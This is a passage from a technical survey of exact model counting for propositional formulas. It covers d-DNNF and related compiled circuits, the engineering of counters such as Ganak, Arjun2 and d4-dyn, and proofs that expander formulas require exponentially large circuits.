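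Huang and Darwiche proved that search with splitting produces exactly the Decision-DNNFs, up to redundant gates. In *Lower Bounds for Exact Model Counting and Applications in Probabilistic Databases*, Beame, Li and colleagues (2013) found that all exact counting methods they knew of could be made to output such circuits without running significantly longer. Lower bounds on the size of Decision-DNNFs therefore also limit how fast these counters can run, and some simple formulas require exponentially large Decision-DNNFs.

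A small circuit does not guarantee a fast search. Beame and colleagues give the example of a formula with no models. Its circuit is the constant "false", but the search may need exponential time to establish that the formula has no models.

### Counting on the circuit

A program counts the models of a d-DNNF in one pass from the literals to the root. Each literal has the value 1, "and" gates multiply the values of their inputs, and "or" gates add them. Before adding, the program doubles an input's value once for each variable that is missing from that input but occurs elsewhere under the same "or" gate.

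| Gate | Variables below it | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | x1, x2 | 1 × 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Q | x5, x6 | 1 × 2 + 1 | 3 |
| R | x4, x5, x6 | 3 + 1 × 2 | 5 |
| Root | x1 to x6 | 3 × 5 + 3 × 2 | 21 |

Without the doubling, the result would be 8, the number of partial assignments that the circuit uses to cover the 21 models. In *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models*, Darwiche builds the correction into the circuit by adding gates such as "x1 or not x1" wherever a variable is missing. For a formula with n variables, this enlarges the circuit by a factor of at most about n.

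This rule can give a wrong count if either condition on the gates fails. The formula (a or b) and (not a or c) is not decomposable, because both parts contain a. Each part has 3 models over its own two variables, so the rule gives 3 × 3 = 9, which is more than the 8 possible assignments. The correct count is 4. The formula (a and b) or c is not deterministic, because both inputs are true when all three variables are true. The rule counts that assignment twice and gives 2 + 4 = 6, but the correct count is 5.

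Decomposability is easy to check by comparing sets of variables. Checking whether an "or" gate is deterministic is as hard as proving that a formula has no models, as *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) explains. A Decision-DNNF avoids this difficulty because its form guarantees determinism.

### What else the circuit can answer

For a weighted count, each literal takes its weight instead of 1, and each missing variable contributes the sum of its two weights instead of a factor of 2. In the pipeline example, every station works with probability 0.9, so P and Q become 0.99 and R becomes 0.981. The root is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.981 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.954, as before. If the third station worked half the time, the same circuit would give 0.887. Beame and Liew (2015), in *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting*, note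 that recording a circuit adds only a constant factor to a search-based counter's running time, though it needs more memory.

Conditioning means fixing some variables before counting. To fix x4 as false, the program sets the literal x4 to 0. R then becomes 2, the part of Root with x3 false becomes 0, and the count is 3 × 2 = 6. For a diagnosis in a Bayesian network, one circuit gives both the numerator and the denominator for any set of symptoms.

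Darwiche showed that a second pass, from the root down, gives the model count for every literal at once. Because an "and" gate never multiplies two parts with the same variable, the root's value is a linear function of each literal's value, and the slope is the number of models that contain that literal. In the chain, x4 contributes 3 × 3 = 9 models in R and 3 × 2 = 6 under Root with x3 false, so 15 models have x4 true. The counts for x1 to x6 are 13, 16, 15, 15, 16 and 13. In the car example, two passes over a circuit would give the share of buildable cars with each option, while a plain counter would need one run per option.

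Once the circuit exists, a program can sample models without counting again after each choice. It starts at the root, chooses one input of each "or" gate with probability proportional to its count, follows all inputs of each "and" gate, and tosses a coin for each missing variable. In the chain, it makes x3 true with probability 15/21, then x4 true with probability 3/5. Each of the 21 models is drawn with probability 1/21.

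This counting method can fail for projected counting, because removing a variable from the circuit can make the inputs of an "or" gate overlap. The circuit "(x and a) or (not x and b)" is deterministic, but without x it becomes "a or b". Its projected count on a and b is 3, while the counting rule gives 2 + 2 = 4. Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always remove even a single variable from a d-DNNF and return another d-DNNF.

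### From OBDDs to d-DNNF

Other compiled forms also allow fast counting, but they differ in succinctness, which is measured by the size of the smallest equivalent circuit. One form is more succinct than another if its smallest circuit is never more than polynomially larger, and for some formulas is smaller by more than any polynomial factor. SDDs are more succinct than OBDDs, and d-DNNFs are more succinct than SDDs.

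A search that never splits into components and always branches on the variables in the same order produces an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD). A sentential decision diagram (SDD) can branch on a whole group of variables at once. It divides the group's possible assignments into mutually exclusive cases and attaches a condition on the other variables to each case. A fixed binary tree over the variables, called a vtree, determines the groups at every level. OBDDs are the special case in which each group contains one variable.

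The hidden weighted bit function shows why branching on groups helps. It returns the value of xi, where i is the number of its n variables that are true, or false if none are. For 011011, i is 4 and x4 is false, so the result is false. An OBDD for this function has exponential size because it reads the variables in a fixed order and, until it has the total, must keep track of which ones were true. Bova (2016), in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, built an SDD that distinguishes 2n cases, such as "exactly 4 variables are true and x4 is one of them". Each case needs a diagram of size about n², so the SDD has size about n³.

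SDDs are less succinct than d-DNNFs because the same vtree applies throughout the circuit. Beame and Liew showed that the vtree of an SDD of size S gives a nearly even split of the variables between two people who, each seeing only the values of their own variables, can compute the function by exchanging about log² S bits. A function that needs about n bits under every nearly even split therefore needs an SDD of size at least about 2^√n. Some DNF formulas with two literals per cube need this many bits but have polynomial-size free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), which are like OBDDs except that the order of the variables can depend on the values so far. Every FBDD is also a d-DNNF, so these formulas have polynomial-size d-DNNFs.

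Structured d-DNNFs and SDDs both obey a vtree, but a structured d-DNNF can be smaller because its "or" gates may join any mutually exclusive conditions. In *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation*, Vinall-Smeeth (2024) found formulas that have small structured d-DNNFs but whose negations need structured d-DNNFs of superpolynomial size. These formulas have no small SDDs, because an SDD can be negated in polynomial time and every SDD is a structured d-DNNF.

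Current counters do not use the full succinctness of d-DNNF. Beame and colleagues illustrate this with an n × n grid of variables and a function that is true when the number of true variables is even and some row is entirely true, or when that number is odd and some column is entirely true. These two cases cannot both hold, and each has an OBDD of size about n², so a d-DNNF can join them with a single "or" gate. But no single variable distinguishes the cases, and every Decision-DNNF for the function has size at least 2^Ω(√n), so a search that only branches on variables cannot find the small circuit.

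Huang and Darwiche tried to compile 27 formulas into OBDDs, FBDDs and d-DNNFs, with limits of 900 seconds and 4 GB of memory. The d-DNNF compiler, which actually produced Decision-DNNFs, finished all 27, while the FBDD compiler finished 24 and the OBDD compiler 21. The table gives the number of wires in each circuit and the time in seconds for four of the formulas. A dash means that the compiler did not finish.

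| Formula | Models | OBDD | FBDD | d-DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, uf200-01 | 112,896 | 8,364 (651 s) | 7,182 (36 s) | 262 (3.7 s) |
| Graph colouring, flat200-1 | 5.4 × 10¹² | – | – | 184,781 (57 s) |
| Hardware circuit, s1488 | 16,384 | 6,188,427 (50 s) | 388,026 (1.1 s) | 51,883 (0.2 s) |
| Hardware circuit, s1423 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | – | – | 738,691 (4.8 s) |

The d-DNNF was the smallest circuit for every formula. The three compilers chose variables in different ways, so the size differences are not due to circuit type alone. Other variable orders might give smaller OBDDs.

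The less succinct forms remain useful because they are easier to combine. Conjoining two OBDDs takes polynomial time if they have the same variable order, as does conjoining two SDDs with the same vtree. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can conjoin any two d-DNNFs.

### Building from the clauses up

Because OBDDs are easy to combine, a program can also start with a small diagram for each clause and join them until one diagram represents the whole formula. Huang and Darwiche describe a well-known weakness of this bottom-up approach, which is that the intermediate diagrams can become too large for memory even if the final one is small.

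ADDMC, a counter by Jeffrey Dudek, Vu Phan and Moshe Vardi, reduces this problem by eliminating variables early. It stores tables of counts compactly as algebraic decision diagrams, which have numbers instead of true and false at their ends. The counter multiplies the tables of the clauses and sums over each variable as soon as no remaining clause contains it. According to *Model Counting in the Wild*, this early elimination accounts for much of ADDMC's performance.

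For the chain, ADDMC could start with (x1 or x2) and sum over x1, which gives a table for x2 with the value 1 for false and 2 for true. Multiplying by (x2 or x3) and summing over x2 gives a table for x3 with the values 2 and 3, the same table as in the tensor-network example. The tables for x4, x5 and x6 contain 3 and 5, then 5 and 8, then 8 and 13. Summing over x6 gives the model count, 21.

The size of the tables depends on how many variables are handled at once. DPMC, a later counter by the same three developers, therefore plans the calculation before running it. The plan is a tree of clauses that determines which tables to multiply and when to sum over each variable.

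A bottom-up counter doesn't need to branch or cache components. But its tables also include combinations of values that clauses elsewhere in the formula rule out, and a top-down search with a SAT solver can skip these combinations. ADDMC returns a number instead of a circuit, so it has to run again when the weights change.

### From Relsat to D4

The top-down method developed over about two decades. Relsat, published in 2000, split formulas into components during the search. In 2004 Darwiche's c2d compiled formulas into d-DNNF, and Cachet combined component caching with learned clauses. Before searching, c2d computes a tree that specifies which variables to set so that the formula splits into components. With suitable caching, this approach guarantees a running time that is exponential only in the treewidth. Cachet instead looks for components after each branching, which takes time at every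 step but lets it find splits that a plan made in advance would miss.

Huang and Darwiche reported that planning ahead could be orders of magnitude faster on structured formulas, such as those from hardware circuits. On random 3-SAT formulas, where a plan helps less, c2d was still competitive. They cautioned that the programs differed in other ways too.

In 2006 sharpSAT refined Cachet's approach, and in 2012 Dsharp turned sharpSAT into a compiler that outputs the circuit. D4, from 2017, also compiles to Decision-DNNF but decides during the search how to divide the formula, so each division can take account of the values already set.

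## How current exact counters are built

Exact counters in 2026 still run the search described above. They set a variable, split what remains into components and look up each component in the cache. Most of the progress since D4 comes from smaller cache entries, better variable ordering, more simplification before the search, and an earlier handover to a SAT solver. Ganak combines nearly all of these. Fichte and Hecher describe its competition version as based on sharpSAT and two later counters, SharpSAT-TD and GPMC.

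### Hashed cache keys

A cache entry holds a component's count and a key that identifies the component. Cachet used the full text of the clauses as the key. sharpSAT shortened it to two lists of numbers, one for the component's variables and one for its clauses. These lists are enough to reconstruct the component. For example, if clause 7 is (a or b or c) and the key lists clause 7 and the variables b and c but not a, the search must have set a to false, leaving (b or c). If a were true, the clause would already be satisfied and would not be in the key.

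Bartal, Fried and Lagniez (2026) note in *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* that sharpSAT also omits from the key every clause that originally had only two literals. Such a clause never shrinks, because once one of its literals is false the other must be true. In the chain formula, the key for (x5 or x6) contains only the numbers 5 and 6.

Keys still grow with the component. A component with 100 variables and 200 longer clauses needs a key of 300 numbers. Ganak passes this list through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of bits, and stores only the resulting 64 bits, so more components fit in the same memory.

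The risk is a collision, in which two different components have the same hash. The counter would then use the count of the wrong component. To bound this risk, Ganak picks its hash function at random from a family in which any two different keys collide with probability at most 2.004/2⁶⁴. A run that stores t components has fewer than t² pairs of them, so the probability of any collision is at most

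t² × 2.004 / 2⁶⁴.

As long as this is no more than δ, the answer is exact with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the limit is about 680 million components. If a run exceeds the limit during the search, Ganak starts again with 128 bits, which raises the limit to about 2 × 10¹⁸. Making δ 100 times smaller lowers the limit only by a factor of 10.

*GANAK* tested each new feature on 1,650 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The PAR-2 score is the average running time, with each unfinished run counted as twice the limit. With all new features off, the score was 3,020 seconds. Hashed keys alone reduced it only to 3,008. Branching only on an independent support, a set of variables that fixes all the others, reduced it to 2,495, and the two together reduced it to 2,382. Hashed keys probably help more with this branching because a search restricted to a few well-chosen variables reaches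 the same components more often, which makes a larger cache more useful.

Other features had smaller effects. One steers the search away from variables in recently cached components, because once a branch sets one of a component's variables, that component cannot recur further down the branch. Another restarts the search once, after 5,000 decisions, keeping the cache and the variable scores. Choosing variables partly at random, which often helps SAT solvers, made Ganak much slower. On a larger set of 2,031 formulas, all simplified beforehand by the same program, Ganak finished 1,587 and sharpSAT 1,519.

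### Branching along a tree decomposition

SharpSAT-TD, which Tuukka Korhonen and Matti Järvisalo introduced in 2021, changes the order in which sharpSAT sets variables. Before the search, it computes a tree decomposition of the formula's graph. The decomposition is a tree whose nodes, called bags, are sets of variables. The variables of each clause appear together in at least one bag, and the bags containing any given variable are connected in the tree. The decomposition's width is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the graph's treewidth is the smallest width of any decomposition.

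For the chain, the bags {x1, x2}, {x2, x3} and so on up to {x5, x6} form a line. Setting both variables of a middle bag, such as x3 and x4, cuts the formula into independent parts. A search that always sets the middle bag of each part next halves the problem every time. In a chain of 1,000 variables, it sets about 20 variables along any path before nothing is left to split.

Many practical formulas have a treewidth k so large that the 2ᵏ bound on running time is useless. SharpSAT-TD therefore uses the tree decomposition only as a guide when choosing which variable to branch on. Counters usually score a variable by how many clauses contain it and how often it has been involved in recent contradictions. SharpSAT-TD combines this score with a preference for variables near the top of the decomposition. Like Cachet, it still looks for components after each branching.

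Finding the best decomposition is a hard problem, so counters run a heuristic program, usually FlowCutter, for a fixed time. Bartal and colleagues report that on easy formulas this step may take longer than the search time it saves. On hard formulas, several of their runs finished within the time limit only with a decomposition.

### Simplifying the formula first

A preprocessor rewrites the formula before the search starts, and in a counter it must preserve the number of models. SAT solvers have long preprocessed formulas too, but many of their rewriting rules preserve only the existence of a model. In the chain, for example, no variable is ever negated, so a SAT solver may set all six to true and delete every clause. The formula is still satisfiable, but only one of its 21 models is left.

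Arjun, a 2022 program by Mate Soos and Kuldeep Meel, finds variables that the counter does not need to count. It first looks for clauses that define one variable in terms of others, such as those the Tseitin transformation produces. For the remaining variables it uses a test based on a theorem by Alessandro Padoa. To test whether a, b, c and d determine u in the reliability formula, Arjun makes a second copy of the formula with new variables u′ and v′ but the same a, b, c and d. It then uses a SAT solver to look for a model of both copies in which u is true and u′ is false. No such model exists, so a, b, c and d determine u.

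A preprocessor can eliminate a determined variable without changing the count. To eliminate u, it combines every clause that contains u with every clause that contains "not u", drops the combinations that are always true, and deletes the original clauses. For example, it combines (u or v) with (not u or a) to get (v or a). Eliminating u and v from the two-route formula gives the same four clauses over a, b, c and d as multiplying out.

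With n routes, eliminating all the auxiliary variables would bring back the 2ⁿ clauses that the transformation was meant to avoid. Preprocessors therefore eliminate a variable only if the number of clauses stays within a bound. With four routes, the first two eliminations reduce the number of clauses from 13 to 11 and then to 10, but the next two would raise it to 11 and then to 16. In a projected count, a preprocessor may eliminate any variable outside the chosen set, even if the other variables don't determine its value.

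Soos and Meel (2024), in *Engineering an Efficient Preprocessor for Model Counting*, present Arjun2, which adds rewriting steps that would take too long for SAT solving but pay off for counting:

- Backbone detection looks for variables that have the same value in every model. Arjun2 draws 30 varied models and rules out every variable that takes both values. A SAT solver checks the few that remain. Sampling is cheap here because most formulas in counting competitions have models that are easy to find.
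- Vivification shortens clauses. To see whether a literal in a clause is necessary, Arjun2 sets all the clause's other literals to false and calls a SAT solver. If there is no model, the shorter clause follows from the formula and replaces the longer one.
- Sparsification deletes clauses that follow from the rest. Given (a or b) and (not b or c), the clause (a or c) is redundant, since a false a forces b and then c to be true.

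Sparsification needs one solver call per clause, and each call must specify which of the other clauses are active. An ordinary SAT solver would reprocess thousands of these settings on every call. Arjun2 uses a small solver from SharpSAT-TD that updates only the settings that changed. It also stores the models it finds, so it can answer many later vivification queries without a search.

A redundant clause can force variables earlier, but it can also prevent a split. When x3 is true, the chain splits into a left part with x1 and x2 and a right part with x4, x5 and x6. Adding the redundant clause (x1 or x2 or x5) would remove no models but would join the two parts. Arjun2 therefore passes its redundant clauses to the counter in a separate list, which the counter uses to force values but ignores when it looks for components. Only a modified version of Ganak could read this list at the time.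 When Soos and Meel switched off three features in turn, this one made the most difference.

On 200 competition formulas, Arjun2 cut the median number of variables by 43.2 per cent and the median number of clauses by 86.9 per cent. The table gives PAR-2 scores in seconds for five counters with a one-hour limit. Lower scores are better. BiPe is an older preprocessor.

| Counter | No preprocessing | Arjun2 | SharpSAT-TD's preprocessor | BiPe |
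|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPMC | 2,954 | 2,175 | 2,082 | 2,192 |
| D4 | 3,175 | 2,150 | 2,387 | 2,146 |
| Ganak | 3,319 | 1,964 | 1,907 | 2,036 |
| SharpSAT-TD | 3,010 | 1,669 | 1,919 | 2,029 |
| ExactMC | 2,176 | 1,575 | 1,681 | 1,735 |

ExactMC always runs a built-in preprocessor, so its first figure is not comparable with the others. Without preprocessing, the other four counters differ by at most 366 seconds, while Arjun2 lowers each one's score by about 780 to 1,360 seconds. The best preprocessor depends on the counter. Arjun2 gives the lowest score with SharpSAT-TD and ExactMC, SharpSAT-TD's preprocessor gives the lowest with GPMC and Ganak, and BiPe gives the lowest with D4, by a few seconds. These runs did not use the separate list of redundant clauses, which might have helped Arjun2 with Ganak.

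### Ganak2

Soos and Meel (2025), in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, redesigned Ganak around the point where counting becomes a satisfiability check. Once the search has assigned every variable in an independent support, the remaining formula has either one model or none, so the solver only needs to check whether it is satisfiable. The original Ganak already used this fact. Ganak2 also applies SAT-solving techniques to the remaining formula, then returns to the counting search without losing its state.

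The second change is to keep two sets of variables. The first set controls when the counter may switch to SAT solving, and it should be small so that the switch comes early. The second contains the variables on which the counter may branch, and it can be larger. Its extra variables do not change the count if the first set determines their values, because each model of the first set then extends to the second in exactly one way.

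The reliability formula shows how a larger branching set can help. The links a, b, c and d form an independent support, but the counter may also be allowed to branch on u, which stands for "a and b". If u is true, a and b must be true and c and d are unrestricted, which gives 4 models. If u is false, v must be true, so c and d are true and a and b are not both true, which gives 3 models. Branching once on u almost finishes the count, while a search restricted to the four links has to branch more times.

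According to the software archive for *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (2025), the median formula had 2,297 variables, of which 208 were to be counted. After simplification, 410 variables remained. The smaller set had a median of 89 variables and the branching set 182. Finding the additional branching variables took a median of about 45 seconds, nearly all of it in SAT calls.

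The third change, chronological backtracking, affects how a counter backtracks after a contradiction. A modern SAT solver often traces the cause to a much earlier decision and undoes many decisions at once, which in a counter can discard completed counts. Suppose the search has set x1 to x50 in order and has already counted all models with x40 true. While it explores x40 false, a contradiction yields a clause that contains only x3 and x50. A SAT solver would jump back to x3 and discard everything after it, including the count for x40 true. If a counter kept that count and later entered the same branch again, it would count the same models twice.

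With chronological backtracking, the solver undoes only the last decision, x50, and continues from there. This complicates the bookkeeping. *Lazy Reimplication in Chronological Backtracking* (2025) points out that a conventional solver sets each literal as early as possible, while a chronological one may set it later. In the example, x50 gets its forced value after x49, although x3 alone was enough to force it. The solver needs extra steps to detect and repair such delays. Chronological backtracking also improves performance on SAT competition problems, which don't require counting.

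Soos and Meel ran Ganak2 on 1,600 formulas from past model counting competitions, half of them projected, with a limit of one hour each. It finished 1,121, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier approach. It also needed less memory. Each Ganak run was given 9 GB, while D4, GPMC and SharpSAT-TD had 45 GB each.

### Spreading the search over many machines

A SAT solver running on many machines can stop as soon as one of them finds a model, but a counter has to finish every part of the search, so the slowest machine determines the total time. The simplest approach divides the formula into many subproblems in advance and distributes them among the machines. Xu and colleagues explain that this often works badly because the division can take a long time, nobody knows beforehand which subproblems will be hard, and different machines may count the same component.

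Their program, gDMC, uses work-stealing instead. One worker starts with the whole formula while the others are idle. A coordinating process asks a busy worker to share unfinished branches with idle workers, and the busy worker sends the branches to them directly. Each transfer is small because every worker already has the formula and needs only the values set so far and the component's variables. To limit communication, a worker checks for requests only once every 1,000 decisions and never gives away a subproblem with fewer than 30 variables.

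Work stealing interferes with the cache. If a worker branches on x and gives away the branch in which x is false, it cannot store the count of the formula it was working on, or of any larger formula that contains it, because one of the two terms in the sum is missing. gDMC therefore gives away only the oldest unfinished branches, near the top of the search. This prevents the worker from caching a few large components, but it can cache the many small ones below as usual.

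Learned clauses can make a stored count too low when another component in the same branch has no models, and this problem is also worse on many machines. On one machine, the counter eventually finds that the other component has no models and deletes the affected entries. If the other component is on a different machine, the first worker may never receive that result. gDMC therefore uses a SAT solver to confirm that every component has a model before it offers any of them to other workers. This takes few calls because gDMC shares components only near the top of the search tree.

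In tests on competition formulas with 128 processor cores and a 15-minute limit, gDMC solved more formulas than three earlier distributed counters, dCountAntom (35), DisCount (104) and DMC (108). DMC also rounds its counts to ordinary machine precision, so its large counts are not exact. gDMC's median speed-up rose steadily from 2 to 128 cores, and on many hard formulas the speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of cores.

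Even a perfect speed-up helps only a little with the hardest formulas. With 128 cores, 127 do the counting. If each additional variable doubles the work, those 127 cores can handle about seven more variables than one core in the same time.

### Reusing work between similar formulas

Designers of a road network or a product often change a few rules and then need a new count. A compiled circuit can be reused for new queries on the same formula, but it does not help when clauses are added or removed. Bartal and colleagues built d4-dyn, an extension of D4 that keeps its cache from one formula to the next.

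The short keys described above are not safe for this purpose. The formula (x1 or x2) has 3 models, and adding the clause (not x1 or not x2) in a later version reduces the count to 2. sharpSAT's key leaves out two-literal clauses, so both formulas get the same key, and the counter would return 3 for the second. D4's keys have the same defect. d4-dyn therefore stores the full text of each component, as Cachet did, which takes more memory.

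The full text has the advantage of letting the program recognize components that differ only in variable names. d4-dyn renames variables in an order based on how often each literal occurs, so (x1 or x2) and (x5 or x6) receive the same key. Weighted counting would need further checks, because variables with different weights are not interchangeable.

Bartal and colleagues tested the program on 264 argumentation frameworks, which are networks of arguments that attack each other. The task was to count the sets of arguments that are acceptable together. They changed each framework at random to obtain a sequence of 1,000 formulas, and allowed one hour per sequence. d4-dyn finished 203 sequences, D4 finished 167 and Ganak 148. Part of d4-dyn's lead came from not having to restart for each formula, as D4 and Ganak did. With sharing switched off, d4-dyn finished 187 sequences. Keeping the cache raised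 this to 188, and recognizing renamed components raised it to 203.

Sharing a cache between formulas saved far more time on easy sequences than on hard ones. The median improvement in running time was 1,200 per cent, but the larger cache made the program a few per cent slower on some of the hardest sequences. In one sequence, the counter without sharing ran out of time after 921 formulas, while both versions with a shared cache finished all 1,000. The number of failed cache lookups fell from 71,691 to below 20,000.

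The branching rule also mattered. Counting finished on 203 sequences with a simple rule that picks the variable occurring in the most clauses, and on 171 with a rule that also takes past contradictions into account. The second rule is usually better for a single formula, but past contradictions differ from one formula to the next, so the search takes different paths and reuses cached components less often.

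A second test removed clauses one at a time to find a small part of a formula that still has few models. Removing a clause never invalidates a tree decomposition, so d4-dyn can compute one at the start and reuse it. This reuse helped most on the hardest formulas, where sharing the cache helped least. d4-dyn was faster than Ganak on most families of formulas. The main exception was a group from operations research, where Ganak was the fastest on 70 of the 72 formulas that took D4 between 100 and 1,000 seconds to count once. Ganak's preprocessor often solves these formulas without any search, whereas d4-dyn must skip preprocessing to keep its stored counts valid.

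## Formulas whose compiled circuits must be huge

A counter that records its search as a circuit needs at least as many steps as the circuit has gates. Better caches and variable orders help it find a small circuit, but some formulas have no small circuit.

### Small treewidth gives a small circuit

A formula with n variables and treewidth w has a d-DNNF of size about n · 2ʷ. Every clause fits into some bag of a tree decomposition, so once the variables in a bag have values, the part of the formula below the bag shares no unassigned variable with the rest. The number of ways to complete that part depends only on the values in the bag, so one gate for each bag and setting of its variables is enough. "And" gates join the separate branches of the tree, and "or" gates branch on the variables that are in a bag but not in the one above it. With about n bags of at most w + 1 variables, this gives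 n · 2ʷ gates up to a small constant factor. The table shows the result for 1,000 variables.

| Treewidth | Gates | Memory at 16 bytes per gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 16 megabytes |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 17 terabytes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 18 billion terabytes |

*On OBDDs for CNFs of bounded treewidth* (Razgon, 2013) gives this bound for both DNNFs (decomposable circuits that need not be deterministic) and SDDs. *Knowledge Compilation, Width and Quantification* (2018) proves a similar one for the Decision-DNNFs that counters produce, with an unspecified constant factor in the exponent. OBDDs benefit much less from low treewidth. For every fixed treewidth k, Razgon constructs formulas whose OBDDs grow at least as fast as n^(k/4). An OBDD reads all variables in a single order, so it has to carry information about several branches of the tree at once, while a decomposable circuit can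 use an "and" gate to handle the branches separately.

High treewidth does not force a large circuit. The single clause (x1 or x2 or ... or x100) has treewidth 99 because all its variables share a clause, but a search needs only 99 branchings to count its models. The incidence graph avoids this problem. It has a node for every variable and every clause, and joins each variable to the clauses that contain it, so a single clause becomes a star with treewidth 1. According to *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (2016), a formula of size n whose incidence graph has treewidth k has a DNNF of size 2^O(k) · n. Merging nodes with the same neighbours can lower the treewidth further, but some formulas whose merged graph has treewidth k need DNNFs of size n^Ω(k).

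### Expander formulas have no small circuit

Any graph gives a formula with one variable per vertex and one clause (x or y) for each edge xy. The chain formula comes from a path. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is trivial, because setting every variable to true satisfies it.

An expander is a graph that has few edges but is hard to cut. Each vertex has at most d neighbours, but every set S of up to half the vertices has at least c · |S| neighbours outside the set, for a fixed c > 0. A long path fails the second condition because its first half has only one neighbour outside. Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* that for expanders with d = 3, every DNNF of the formula has size 2^Ω(n).

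The argument uses rectangles. A rectangle is a set of assignments formed by splitting the variables into two groups, listing settings for each group, and combining every setting on one list with every setting on the other. If the groups are x1 to x3 and x4 to x6, two rectangles cover the models of the chain formula. One contains the 3 × 5 models in which x3 is true, and the other contains the 2 × 3 models in which x3 is false.

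1. Every gate gives a rectangle. For any model, follow the circuit down from the root, taking one true input of each "or" gate and all inputs of each "and" gate. Because the inputs of an "and" gate share no variables, the gates on the way form a tree. If the trees of two models both contain gate g, swapping the parts below g gives another valid tree. The models whose trees contain g therefore form a rectangle, with the variables below g as one group.
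2. A small circuit gives a small cover. Walk down from the root to a gate with between a third and two thirds of all variables below it, record its rectangle, delete the gate and start again. (Once too few variables remain, use the root.) Each round deletes a gate, so a circuit with s gates gives at most s rectangles, which together contain exactly the models. If the circuit is deterministic, the rectangles do not overlap.
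3. Every such split cuts many clauses. In an expander with d = 3, the smaller group has at least n/3 variables, so it has at least cn/3 neighbours in the other group. Among the clauses that link the groups, we can then pick m ≥ cn/9 that have no variables in common.
4. Every rectangle is small. Take one of these clauses, (x or y). Either x is true throughout the rectangle or y is, because otherwise the rectangle would combine a setting with x false and a setting with y false. Each rectangle thus makes at least m variables true. Requiring one more variable to be true leaves at most 8/9 of the models, so the rectangle contains at most (8/9)ᵐ of them, and a cover needs at least (9/8)ᵐ rectangles.

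The fraction 8/9 comes from turning each model with x true into a model with x false, by making x false and its three neighbours true. At most 8 models lead to the same result, since only the old values of the three neighbours are lost, so at most 8/9 of the models have x true. If every split cuts 1,000 separate clauses, the circuit needs more than 10⁵¹ gates. For the chain, a split in the middle cuts only one clause, so the bound is trivial, as expected for a formula with small circuits.

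The first two steps come from *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2016), and the last two come from the 2014 proof, which makes the same swap directly inside the circuit. The 2016 version is more general because communication complexity already had strong bounds on rectangle covers. That field studies exchanges like the one in Beame and Liew's argument about SDDs, where each of two people knows only one group of the variables. Every possible exchange corresponds to a rectangle on which the answer is constant, so if the two people need to exchange only a few bits, there are few rectangles.

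Bova and colleagues used a bound that Stasys Jukna and Georg Schnitger proved in 2002. It applies to a formula whose variables are the possible edges of a graph with v vertices and whose clauses each forbid one of about v² chosen triangles. Every balanced cover of the formula's satisfying assignments needs 2^Ω(v²) rectangles, even if each rectangle splits the variables differently, so every DNNF for the formula has size exponential in the number of variables.

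The same method shows that requiring determinism can make a circuit much larger. Take an n × n grid of variables and test for each row whether its number of true variables is divisible by 3. Let R be true if an odd number of rows pass, let C be the same for columns, and let the function be "R or C". R and C each have an OBDD of size about n², so joining them with one "or" gate gives a small DNNF. That gate is not deterministic, because R and C can both be true, and every d-DNNF for the function has size 2^Ω(n).

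### What the bounds mean for counters

None of these proofs assumes anything about running times, so the refutation of ETH and SETH in 2026 does not affect them. Before 2014, the standard argument that some CNF formulas have no small DNNF assumed that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

Almost all exact counters construct a DNNF as they run, at least implicitly, so they take exponential time on expander formulas, whatever variables they pick or results they cache. Preprocessing does not help either. An expander formula is satisfied when all variables are true, and it stays satisfied if any single one is switched to false. No variable is therefore determined by the others, so a program like Arjun finds nothing to eliminate. Adding auxiliary variables also fails, because they can be projected out of a DNNF without making it larger.

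The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 do count these formulas in time 2^o(n), because every clause has two literals. They cannot be building a DNNF as they run. They subtract terms as well as add them, and a DNNF has no subtraction gate. Their advantage begins only at the astronomical sizes described earlier.

### Random formulas

In *Phase Transition Behavior in Knowledge Compilation* (2020), Gupta, Roy and Meel measured circuits for random formulas in which every clause has the same number of literals. They compiled 1,000 formulas, most with 20 to 70 variables, at each of a range of clause densities (the number of clauses divided by the number of variables). The work took more than 40,000 hours of computation.

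For random formulas with three literals per clause, the average d-DNNF was small at low density, largest at about 1.8 clauses per variable, and small again at high density. The peak was at the same density for c2d, Dsharp and D4, although they divide formulas in different ways. It is well below the satisfiability threshold, which is near 4.26 clauses per variable according to Dias and Lima. Large random formulas almost always have a model below the threshold and almost never above it, and those close to it are the hardest for SAT solvers.

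A low-density formula splits into components that the compiler can treat separately, and in a high-density formula most branches soon reach a contradiction. At a density of around 1.8, the clauses tie most of the variables together but still leave about 10¹³ models for 70 variables. The random formula uf200-01 compiled into a d-DNNF with only 262 wires in Huang and Darwiche's experiment because it belongs to a family drawn from near the satisfiability threshold, where few models are left.

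SDDs also peaked at a density of 1.8. OBDDs peaked at 2.0 if the program could reorder variables as it went, and at 1.5 if it could not. Older counters had their worst case at lower densities, 1.2 for a procedure that only branches and 1.5 for one that also splits formulas into components. The peak therefore depends partly on the method.

Compile times for d-DNNFs and SDDs peaked within 0.3 of the density at which the circuits were largest. OBDD times rose steeply near the peak without a matching fall afterward, probably because the OBDD program adds clauses one by one in random order. A formula with four clauses per variable therefore passes through a density of 2, where the diagrams are largest.

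The size of a compiled circuit depends on the formula's number of models as well as its clause density. Among formulas with three clauses per variable, circuit size varied markedly with the number of models, but at low densities the number of models made little difference.

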